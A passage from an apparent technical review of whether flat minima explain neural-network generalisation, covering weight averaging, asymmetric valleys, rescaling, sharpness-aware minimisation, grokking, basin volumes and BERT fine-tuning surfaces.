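To rule out such models, the paper also assumes that the model's expected loss approaches the best possible value as the dataset grows, however slowly. The model's predictions must then be uncertain in roughly the places where the true labels are uncertain. If the model's outputs are also bounded, the true function does not bend too much, and the model fits the training data in those places at least as well as the true function does, then flatness makes the loss approach its best value faster. The excess loss in those places falls roughly as $n^{-2/5}$ for a dataset of size $n$, regardless of the network's width. This is the best rate any method can achieve for functions of this kind.

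These guarantees cover networks with one input and one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a language model. The counterexample has the same restriction, but one case is enough to refute the claim that flatness always implies generalisation. Simulations with more data also gave better results than the run with ten points. With 80, 160 or 400 noisy examples and random starting weights, large learning rates led to flat solutions that were smooth and, with more data, close to the true function, while small learning rates led to sharper solutions that overfitted. But the outcome depended on the starting weights. When Qiao and Wang trained a network on 80 examples, starting from weights that already fitted every noisy label confidently, the network slowly became even more confident.

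## Image classifiers on CIFAR, where the test surface is shifted

In the regression, an unlucky sample moved the training minimum away from the test minimum. Izmailov and colleagues found a similar displacement in real networks when they plotted training loss and test error over the same planes of weights. The two surfaces had similar shapes, but their lowest regions did not line up. They mainly used ResNet-164, a 164-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started from random weights, so this was ordinary training, not fine-tuning of a general pretrained model.

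### Stochastic weight averaging

The plots were part of the case for stochastic weight averaging, a training method that aims for the middle of the low-loss region. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves the weights downhill on the loss of that batch. The learning rate sets the length of the steps, and it usually falls towards zero so that the weights settle. Stochastic weight averaging keeps the steps long and averages away the noise they cause:

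1. Train the network in the ordinary way for about 75% of the usual number of epochs (passes over the training data).
2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with one that falls and jumps back up in repeated cycles.
3. Save the weights after every epoch, or at the lowest learning rate of each cycle.
4. Add each saved copy $w$ to a running average, where $n$ is the number of copies already in it:

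$$w_{\text{SWA}}\leftarrow\frac{n\,w_{\text{SWA}}+w}{n+1}$$

5. Pass the training data through the averaged network once, to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

The average does not affect the training steps. In the plotted planes, SGD with long steps moved around near the edge of the region of good networks and never reached the centre. Izmailov and colleagues explain this with a property of random noise in many dimensions. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts each of a million weights from a central value. Nearly every noisy copy of the network is then about 10 away from the centre, because $0.01\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=10$. The average of 25 independent copies is about 2 away. Successive copies from one run are not independent, so the distance shrinks more slowly.

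Izmailov and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate for 300 epochs. Individual copies of the network saved during training had an accuracy of about 65%, but the average of all the copies from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%.

### The line between the ordinary solution and the average

Izmailov and colleagues then plotted both surfaces along the line from the ordinary SGD solution to the weight average. The ordinary solution was near the edge of a wide, flat region of the training loss, and the loss rose steeply just beyond that edge. The average was well inside the flat region and had a slightly higher training loss. Test error was lowest near the average, some distance from the point with the lowest training loss. They found the same pattern with a second network, VGG-16.

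For ResNet-164, the average's test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary solution's. One sentence in section 3.4 of the paper mistakenly reverses this comparison, but the paper's plots, accuracy tables and remaining text all show that the average had the lower test error.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Average, same number of epochs | Average, 1.5 times as many epochs |
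|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |

Izmailov and colleagues also measured test error along ten random directions from each solution. The ordinary solution looked like a minimum of the test surface on those plots, because test error rose in all ten directions. Only the direction towards the average led to a nearby point with lower test error.

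These plots compare penalised training loss with test error rate, so some of the displacement could come from the difference between the two quantities. He et al. removed this doubt by plotting loss for both the training and test data.

### Asymmetric valleys and the shift gap

He et al. noticed that the loss around a solution often rises gently on one side and steeply on the other. They call a direction asymmetric if, between two distances $\zeta$ and $r$ from the solution, the slope stays below some value $p$ on the gentle side and exceeds $c\,p$ on the steep side, with $c>1$. The definition excludes points closer than $\zeta$, where the slopes are very small. An asymmetric valley is a minimum with at least one asymmetric direction. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, they found a direction in which the slope between distances 1.2 and 2.5 was below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the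 other. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each, and found directions with $c>2$ at every solution.

The shift gap is their measure of how closely the two surfaces match after a shift of $\delta$:

$$\xi_\delta(w)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le R}\left|L'_{\text{test}}(w+v+\delta)-L_{\text{train}}(w+v)\right|$$

Here $L'_{\text{test}}$ is the test loss with the difference in height between the two minima removed, and $R$ is the radius of the comparison. In practice, He and colleagues computed the gap along one direction at a time.

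| Network and dataset | Direction | Shift | Gap before shifting | Gap after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Asymmetric | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.0335 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | Asymmetric | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.0699 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric | 1 | 0.439 | 0.119 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 1 | 0.0431 | 0.0197 |

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, shifting the test curve by 0.4 removed 85% of the mismatch. In the other three cases, a shift removed between 54% and 73%, so the curves also differed somewhat in shape.

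He et al. attribute the shift to sampling, the same cause as in the regression. A different sample of training images would have put the training minimum somewhere else.

### Why the gentle side can be better

Their main theorem assumes an asymmetric valley and a test surface that is nearly a shifted copy of the training surface. If the shift is equally likely to go either way, a point on the gentle side of the training minimum has a lower expected test loss than the minimum itself, provided the distance between them is no greater than the shift.

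A valley with a single weight shows why. Let the training loss be $0.1w$ for positive $w$ and $0.5|w|$ for negative $w$, so the minimum is at 0 and the left side is five times as steep as the right. The test loss is the same curve, shifted by 1 to the right or left with equal probability.

| Chosen $w$ | Training loss | Test loss, curve moved right | Test loss, curve moved left | Average test loss |
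|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the model is at the training minimum, a shift of the test surface to the right raises the test loss a lot because it leaves the model on the steep side. Moving to $w=1$ avoids that increase and adds only 0.1 to the test loss after a shift to the left. The best choice of $w$ therefore has a higher training loss than the minimum.

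A second theorem gives one reason averaging tends to find such points. In the same valley, SGD with a learning rate of 1 that starts at $-0.05$ jumps to $0.45$, because the slope there is steep. It then returns in steps of 0.1 through $0.35$, $0.25$, $0.15$ and $0.05$ to $-0.05$, and the cycle repeats. Five of the six positions are on the gentle side, and their average is $0.2$. Lowering the learning rate would instead bring the weight to the training minimum at 0.

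To test this on real networks, He and colleagues started from weight averages and continued training with a small learning rate. Each network reached a point with lower training loss without crossing a barrier.

| Network, CIFAR-100 | Average: training accuracy | Average: test accuracy | After more training: training accuracy | After more training: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 78.94% | 97.52% | 78.29% |
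| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 80.69% | 99.12% | 76.56% |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 72.29% | 99.87% | 71.46% |

Training accuracy rose and test accuracy fell in all three cases, which is good evidence that the point with the lowest training loss in a valley need not be the best place to stop. However, after the extra training, ResNet-110 was 19 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, and going back to the average recovered only 0.65 of a point. The average may not be the best point in the valley, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in height between the two surfaces, which the shift gap does not include.

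He and colleagues also show that two solutions in the same valley can appear to differ in width because of their positions. They trained a network with batches of 128 images, then continued with batches of 32. The second solution looked wider along random directions, but a path without a barrier connected it to the first. They conclude that the solutions were at different places in one asymmetric valley rather than in two valleys of different width.

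### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the shift is equally likely to go either way, but the measurements do not establish this. All four shifts in the table are positive, and the paper defines the positive side of an asymmetric direction as the gentle one, so in all three asymmetric cases the test minimum was on the gentle side of the training minimum. Fair coin flips would produce that result one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a systematic shift.

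He et al. did not run a proper test, which would mean drawing many training sets from the same pool of images and recording which way the minimum moves each time. Repeating the training with new random seeds would not settle the question, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have a fixed training set and test set.

The conclusion can still hold when the shift is biased. In the one-weight valley, a small move to the right lowers the expected loss as long as the test minimum is on that side more than one time in six. For slopes that differ by a factor of $c$, the threshold is $1/(c+1)$. If the shift usually goes towards the gentle side, moving that way helps even more, but then the benefit comes from a predictable bias rather than protection against an unknown shift.

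The size of the shift also matters. If the test curve shifts by only 0.2, the average test loss is 0.06 at the training minimum and 0.10 at $w=1$, so moving to $w=1$ raises the test loss. The shift is unknown during training, and the averaging procedure does not adjust how far it moves $w$ to match the shift.

The result also depends on the choice of directions. He et al. drew every entry of their directions between 0 and 1, which moves all the weights the same way. They note that directions with entries between $-1$ and $1$ are usually not asymmetric. Li, Tang et al. (2024), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the difference to the signs of the weights. They moved a trained VGG-16 along seven kinds of random direction and found nearly symmetric valleys. When they gave each entry of the direction the same sign as the corresponding weight,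 all seven valleys became clearly asymmetric, with the loss rising more slowly on the side where the weights grow larger in magnitude. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, behaved the same way.

Batch normalisation helps explain why all-positive directions can be asymmetric. Its scaling weights normally start at 1 and stay positive, so they have the same sign as such a direction. When Li, Tang and colleagues started them from values spread evenly around zero, the valley became almost symmetric. Earlier, He and colleagues had suspected that batch normalisation contributed to the asymmetry. In a ResNet-110, they found that averaging only the batch normalisation parameters, 1.41% of the total, raised test accuracy more than averaging an equal number of other weights.

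Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that enlarging the weights keeps the same units active and raises the score of the correct class, which flattens the loss. Overconfidence had a similar effect in the two-class classifier, where larger weights lowered the curvature without improving any decision. A gentle side can therefore result partly from confidence. They did not formally prove their explanation, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

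### Paths from initial to final weights

Many researchers have also tried to judge training from the loss along the straight line between a network's initial and final weights. An influential 2015 study of small networks found that the loss fell steadily along this line and concluded that the tasks were easy to optimise. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) tested whether the shape of the loss along the line is related to test accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying one part of the training at a time, and plotted the test loss along each line, usually for ten runs.

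With standard settings, the loss stayed at the level of random guessing for most of the path and dropped close to the final weights. The changes had no consistent relation to accuracy:

| Training | Shape of the path | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from weights trained on ImageNet | Steady fall | Higher than standard |
| Fewer training examples | Steady fall | Lower than standard |
| More weight decay | Plateau, then a drop | Lower than standard |
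| Constant learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau, then a drop | Highest of three constant rates |
| Constant learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | Steady fall | Lower than at 0.01 |

Without weight decay, loss rose along the path in some runs but not others, and mean accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 92.2% for the standard settings. The distance travelled did not explain the shape of the loss along the path either. The networks moved 1.03 times the size of their initial weights at the highest constant learning rate, 0.88 times at the middle one and 0.22 times at the lowest, but only the middle one produced a plateau.

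This matters for fine-tuning because Hao and colleagues drew the same kind of line for BERT, from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. In the ResNet-18 experiments, loss fell steadily along the path for pretrained models, and they were more accurate. But the path for models trained on too few examples looked almost the same, so its shape cannot identify the better model. Vlaar and Frankle did not test language models.

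### What later work has changed about averaging

Averaging weights also improved accuracy under stricter testing. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, chose all their settings on a separate validation set, so the test images could not influence the choice. They compared ordinary training with stochastic weight averaging and an exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. Both averages beat ordinary training on every network and dataset they tested. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.63% to 78.69% with stochastic weight averaging and to 78.55% with the moving average.

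In some cases, test loss improved much more than accuracy. For VGG-16, the moving average cut test loss from 1.77 to 1.13, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. In a separate run, the average difference between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21 percentage points to 8. Much of the drop in loss therefore probably came from the network becoming less overconfident, which a plot of error rates would hardly show.

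Their experiment suggests that wrong labels are a systematic cause of the shift. They trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images. The moving average reached 65.15% accuracy on correctly labelled test images at epoch 100, while the learning rate was still high. As the learning rate fell, the network memorised the wrong labels, reaching 100% training accuracy but dropping to 55.5% on the test images. The last part of the descent on the training surface made test predictions worse, and stopping earlier, at a high learning rate, avoided this.

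Averaging can also help without any asymmetry or shift. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves this for a symmetric, bowl-shaped loss. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows that the average of $K$ models never has a higher loss than the models have on average, and that the improvement is

$$\frac{1}{4K^2}\sum_{i,j}(\theta_i-\theta_j)^{T}H(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Two models at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ in the bowl $\tfrac12w^2$ each have a loss of 0.5, while averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of 0. This can explain why an average beats the copies in it, as in the jump from 65% to 81.7%, but not why it would beat the training minimum. If the bowl is symmetric and shifts are equally likely either way, the minimum has the lowest expected test loss. Explaining the results of He and colleagues therefore requires a further assumption, such as an asymmetric valley or a shift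 with a preferred direction.

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) makes asymmetry close to the minimum look less likely. When the weights were pushed away from a minimum and SGD brought them back, a symmetric quadratic approximation closely matched the true loss along the way. The theorem about averaging assumes that the asymmetry begins right at the minimum. He and colleagues measured asymmetry that begins further out, at a distance of about 1.2. Their result and the quadratic fit can both be true if late training stays close to the minimum.

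The advantage over ordinary training is also smaller outside CIFAR. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging on seven larger tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Averaged networks reached a target validation score in 78% of the usual number of steps. But when the learning rate fell to zero, the final improvement was slight, and averaging without lowering the learning rate gave worse results on every task except one with very noisy scores. Averaging acted mostly like lowering the learning rate faster. CIFAR networks fit nearly all their training images, which may be why settling into the training minimum harms their test performance more.

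The shift is still a common justification for averaging weights. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) cites it as the usual intuition, including for averages of separately fine-tuned models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that, for a language model, a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints was better than any one of them. The report attributes the improvement to a flatter region of the loss, but comparing the average with the individual checkpoints cannot distinguish that explanation from simple noise reduction.

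## Experiments that separate flatness from generalisation

Weight averaging often both moves a network to a flatter region and raises its test accuracy, so it cannot show whether flatness causes the improvement. Other experiments try to change one without the other. The simplest needs no training and rescales ReLU layers in a way that changes the curvature but none of the predictions.

### Rescaling a network

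Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to argue that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation on their own. A ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the smallest ReLU network has one hidden unit and two weights:

$$\hat y=w_2\max(0,\,w_1x)$$

For positive $w_1$, the output depends only on $x$ and the product $w_1w_2$. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with the answer 1, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$. At such a point the Hessian is

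$$H=2\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Prediction for $x=3$ | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 20,000 | 100 |

The three networks have the same loss on any dataset, and therefore the same generalisation gap. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large, so a network that generalises well can always be made sharper than one that generalises badly. They also show that the low-loss region around every minimum of such networks is infinitely large, so measuring its size instead does not help. In the example, the region extends endlessly along the curve $w_1w_2=1$ and has infinite area.

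The argument concerns how flatness is measured and reveals little about which minima training reaches. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is twice the squared length of the weight vector, so weight decay would favour the flattest of the three networks. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by ordinary training, the flatter ones have tended to generalise better. They also could not construct the same problem for a version of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measure computed by searching only a random subspace.

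Later measures try to remove the dependence on scale. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the curvature of one layer by the size of its weights, so a high value means a sharp minimum despite the name. In the example, $w_2^2$ times the curvature along $w_2$ is $2(w_1w_2)^2$, which is 2 in every row of the table.

### Noisy labels and deliberately bad minima

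Rescaling changes a network's sharpness without affecting its generalisation. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) report nearly the opposite case in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on between 2.5% and 60% of the training images. Among networks that fitted their labels closely, with a training loss below 0.005, the trace of the Hessian hardly changed with the share of wrong labels. Networks that had memorised a large amount of noise generalised poorly, yet the regions they were in were about as flat as those of the other networks. A likely reason is overconfidence, which flattens the loss around wrong labels as well as right ones.

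In two other comparisons, sharper networks generalised better. When 10% of the labels were wrong, some of the narrower networks did best on test images after training with small batches, which left them in sharp regions with a high training loss. Increasing the number of training images raised both the test accuracy and the Hessian. Yang and colleagues suspect that flatness and generalisation go together in published results partly because most researchers study reasonably good models and data. The loss barriers between separately trained networks indicated label noise better than the Hessian did, and they grew with the share of wrong labels even along curved paths chosen to keep the loss low.

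An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks to fail on new data. They added a second set of examples $D_p$ from the same source as the training set $D_t$, and minimised

$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}-\log p(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}-\log\bigl(1-p(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of the correct answer. The first term rewards right answers on the training set and the second rewards wrong answers on the added set. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, two copies of a ResNet-18 with the same initial weights both reached 100% training accuracy. The normally trained copy had a test accuracy of 97.1%, and the sabotaged one 28.2%. The sabotaged network's minimum was much sharper on plots with filter normalisation.

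Huang and colleagues also estimated the volume of each basin, using the threshold definition that Fan and colleagues later adopted. They measured the distance $r(\phi)$ to the basin's edge along 3,000 random directions $\phi$. For a network with $n$ weights, the volume is

$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_\phi\bigl[r(\phi)^n\bigr]$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. On SVHN, the good basins were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. The number is so extreme because of the exponent. With 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 experiment, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume. Huang and colleagues infer that training avoids bad minima because it is so unlikely to run into them. Bad minima were not far away, however. On a toy problem with points arranged in spirals, they found one close to every point they tried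 along the path of ordinary training.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared two solutions on the same training surface. They obtained the bad one by forcing its decision boundary to pass between the training images and similar images from the added set. Yang and colleagues changed the labels, so each of their networks was at the bottom of a different surface. Yang and colleagues also measured curvature at a point, whereas Huang and colleagues measured the distance to the edge of the basin. A confident network can have very low curvature in a basin that isn't especially wide.

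Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, suggest that sharpness reflects how tightly the decision boundary has to fit. They trained small networks to separate two concentric rings totalling 100 points, with 100 random starts for each setting. Randomising the labels led to sharper minima and generally lower test accuracy, as the sabotage experiment would suggest. When they kept the labels correct and moved the rings closer together, sharpness also rose, though far less than with random labels, on relative flatness and one other measure designed to ignore rescaling. Every network still classified all the test points correctly. All the networks in this second experiment trained for 300 epochs, so those with closer rings may also have ended up less confident, which would raise both measures. In larger experiments on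 image classifiers, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that weight decay, data augmentation and even training methods meant to find flat minima often led to sharper solutions that generalised better.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, but its test accuracy rises only much later, so researchers can measure flatness separately in the memorising and generalising phases. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked its relative flatness, a measure on which high values indicate sharpness. It stayed high during memorisation and fell steeply around the time the network began to generalise.

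Han and colleagues also trained networks with a reward for sharpness, since timing alone does not establish a cause. They did this by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the loss. With the reward, a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 reached a validation accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 38% and 43%. When they removed the reward on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, accuracy recovered, and the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9 by the end of training. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, provided that small changes in a network's features do not change the right answer and that the training features represent the data well. But they also applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, which could account for part of the recovery.

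Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the opposite intervention and pushed networks towards flat regions. The networks were one- or two-layer transformers trained to compute $(a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$, for $p=97$ and $p=113$. They trained on 30% of the pairs $(a,b)$, and a run counted as generalising once both training and validation accuracy passed 99%.

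Harwani compared training with weight decay, with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), with both and with neither. Each step of SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, to roughly the highest loss nearby, and then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. Larger values of $\rho$ favour flat regions more strongly, up to a point. He tested nine values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1.25, with five random starts for each setting. He measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, that eigenvalue divided by the squared length of the weight vector, and Han and colleagues' version of relative flatness.

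None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 with neither method. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% did. These are averages for the one-layer transformer and $p=97$:

| Training | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness (high is sharp) | Epochs until it generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.9% | 0.0017 | 26.8 | never |
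| SAM, $\rho=1.25$ | 34.0% | 0.0000097 | 0.06 | never |
| Weight decay | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15.2 | 11,169 |
| Weight decay and SAM, $\rho=1$ | 100% | 0.73 | 741 | 2,798 |

The SAM network was about 16,000 times flatter than the one trained with weight decay, measured by the largest eigenvalue, but it still got two thirds of the held-out sums wrong. Guessing would get about 1% right, so the network had done more than memorise the training sums.

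These flat networks that failed to generalise refute the claim that flatness is enough, but Han and colleagues never made that claim. The networks in the bottom row are more direct evidence against them, because they generalised perfectly although their relative flatness was 28 times that of the networks trained with neither method. The one-layer networks trained with weight decay alone do fit the earlier claim, because their relative flatness was lower than without weight decay. The two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone were extremely sharp, but they are weaker evidence. For $p=113$, all five had passed 99% at some point, but their average validation accuracy in the final results was only 87.6%, so some of them may have been unstable when they were measured.

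To explain why weight decay matters more than flatness, Harwani constructs two small ReLU networks by hand. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit for every training example and outputs zero for everything else. The generalising network has one unit for each combination of the first two inputs. Take $d=10$, 100 training examples and the simplest choice of scale:

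| Network | Hidden units | Trace of the Hessian | Squared length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 100 | 12 | 9,200 |
| Generalising | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The memorising and generalising networks have the same trace, but weight decay strongly favours the generalising one, which has learned the rule. Choosing the network with the smaller largest eigenvalue would favour memorisation. That eigenvalue is 0.12 for the memorising network, where each example affects its own unit, and at least 1 for the generalising network, where about 25 examples share each unit.

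When Harwani added SAM to training with weight decay, the one-layer transformer generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs. The speedup mostly grew with $\rho$ but shrank at the largest value. The two-layer networks sped up by at most a factor of two. Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so the speedup in computation is about half as large, which leaves no reduction in computation for the two-layer networks.

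Harwani's explanation is that SAM makes memorising solutions unstable once weight decay has shrunk the weights. Gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the curvature is below a limit set by the learning rate, and SAM lowers that limit. But in the hand-built example, the generalising network has the larger top eigenvalue, so SAM would destabilise it first. It is also unclear whether flatness caused the faster training. In 17 of the 18 one-layer settings that combined SAM with weight decay, the final network was sharper than with weight decay alone.

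The measure itself is another problem. For large networks, Han and colleagues replaced exact relative flatness with an upper bound that is easier to compute. For one example, it is

$$\lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\bigl(1-\lVert p\rVert^2\bigr)$$

where $W$ contains the last layer's weights, $h$ the features it receives and $p$ the predicted probabilities. As Harwani points out, it changes with the network's confidence even when the chosen classes stay the same. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that it can change even when the probabilities do not. Suppose a two-class model has one feature, equal to 1, and last-layer weights of $1$ and $-1$. Adding 10 to both weights raises both scores by 10 and leaves the probabilities at 0.88 and 0.12, but $\lVert W\rVert^2$ rises from 2 to 202.

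Such shifts also change the effect of rewarding sharpness. Opazo made five pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with identical predictions, deliberately enlarging the shifts in one copy so that its bound was 100 times as high. After one training step with the reward, the largest difference between the copies' probabilities was at least 0.99 in every pair. In the networks as trained, the shifts raised the bound by no more than 12%, so they probably do not explain the original results.

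Opazo's longer runs on CIFAR-10 reproduced part of what Han and colleagues found. The reward lowered test accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after he removed it and changed the optimiser settings as planned. On modular addition, no run showed the delay he had required in advance. He leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary. The reward harms generalisation, but it also conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, which pushes a network towards the confident predictions that make the bound small. The harm could come from that conflict as well as from sharpness.

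### How the amount of data changes the size of a basin

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data and estimated basin volumes using Huang and colleagues' method, with 500 random directions rescaled by filter normalisation. On the loss surface of a small dataset, the networks trained only on that dataset had the largest basins and generalised worst. Networks trained on more data had smaller basins on the same surface and much higher test accuracy. On MNIST, test accuracy was 67.5% with 60 training images and 97.7% with all 60,000.

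The order changes on the surface of the larger dataset, where the basins of the networks trained on little data shrink rapidly and then vanish. The basins of the better networks shrink too, but more slowly, and end up as the largest ones left. Better generalisation therefore came with smaller basins. For the image datasets, the largest radius $r_{\max}$ of the basin that training found followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha}$:

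| Network and dataset | $\alpha$ | Change in radius with ten times the data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.18 | −34% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | −18% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | −54% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | −42% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

The exact exponents mean little, since lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the first one to −0.26. In so many dimensions, the longest of the 500 radii also dominates the volume estimate, so sampling more directions almost always increases the estimate. The ranking of the image networks was more robust and stayed the same with 50 directions. On a spiral dataset and on modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found no power law, and training sometimes led to smaller basins than those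 of networks trained on more data.

With the dataset held fixed, SAM and small batches led to larger basins and somewhat better test accuracy, which is the usual relation between flatness and generalisation. Wrongly labelled examples shrank the basins more than the same number of correctly labelled ones, in line with the sabotage experiment. When comparing two networks, a larger basin is therefore a mildly good sign if only the training method differs, and a bad one if it results from having less data.

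Fan and colleagues also tracked basin volume during grokking in a network with one hidden layer. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly while the volume shrank steadily. This supports Harwani's finding that a network can move to a sharper region as it learns the rule.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The rescaling argument also applies to fine-tuned networks, and it has an exact counterpart in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 changes the curvature without changing any prediction. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with the same settings probably differ little in how their weights are scaled, so comparing their sharpness is safer than comparing the sharpness of unrelated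 networks.

The flat networks that fail on test data refute the claim that flatness guarantees generalisation, but they do not show how often fine-tuning produces such networks. Nearly all of them were trained from random weights. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and Fan and colleagues found large basins with poor generalisation on small datasets. However, a pretrained network already has useful features and may never enter those basins. Weight decay could also have a different effect in fine-tuning. It favoured solutions with small weights in the grokking runs, but a fine-tuned network's weights get most of their size from pretraining, and ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values.

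Han et al. and Harwani fine-tuned two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Rewarding sharpness also delayed generalisation on this task, and combining SAM with weight decay generally made it happen sooner. Harwani counted a model as generalising once its validation accuracy reached 45%, when it could still be misjudging more than half of the held-out sentences. He also says he could not isolate the cause of generalisation on such tasks. The results show that both interventions change how quickly fine-tuned models generalise, but not that flatness is the reason. A closer test is to compare sharpness and accuracy across many models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, as researchers have done with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

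## Small fine-tuning sets: BERT, a time-series model and stellar spectra

In the best-known plots of a fine-tuned language model, Hao and colleagues found that where BERT's training loss was low, its error on the development set (held-out examples that researchers use to compare models) was low too. This is surprising because a small fine-tuning set leaves many directions in weight space poorly constrained, and one would expect the training and test surfaces to differ most there.

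### The BERT surfaces

Hao and colleagues used four datasets, two of them small. RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500 training examples, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, has about 3,700. MNLI, a three-answer version of the RTE task, and SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, are much larger. For comparison, Hao and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights, for 8 epochs on SST-2 and 16 on the others.

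On all four datasets, the fine-tuned models ended in wide regions of low development error that matched the regions of low training loss. The networks trained from scratch reached comparable training losses but ended in narrower regions and generalised worse, especially on MRPC and RTE. Their training-loss and development-error surfaces matched better on MNLI and SST-2. Too little data therefore seemed to make the two surfaces match poorly, but only without pretraining.

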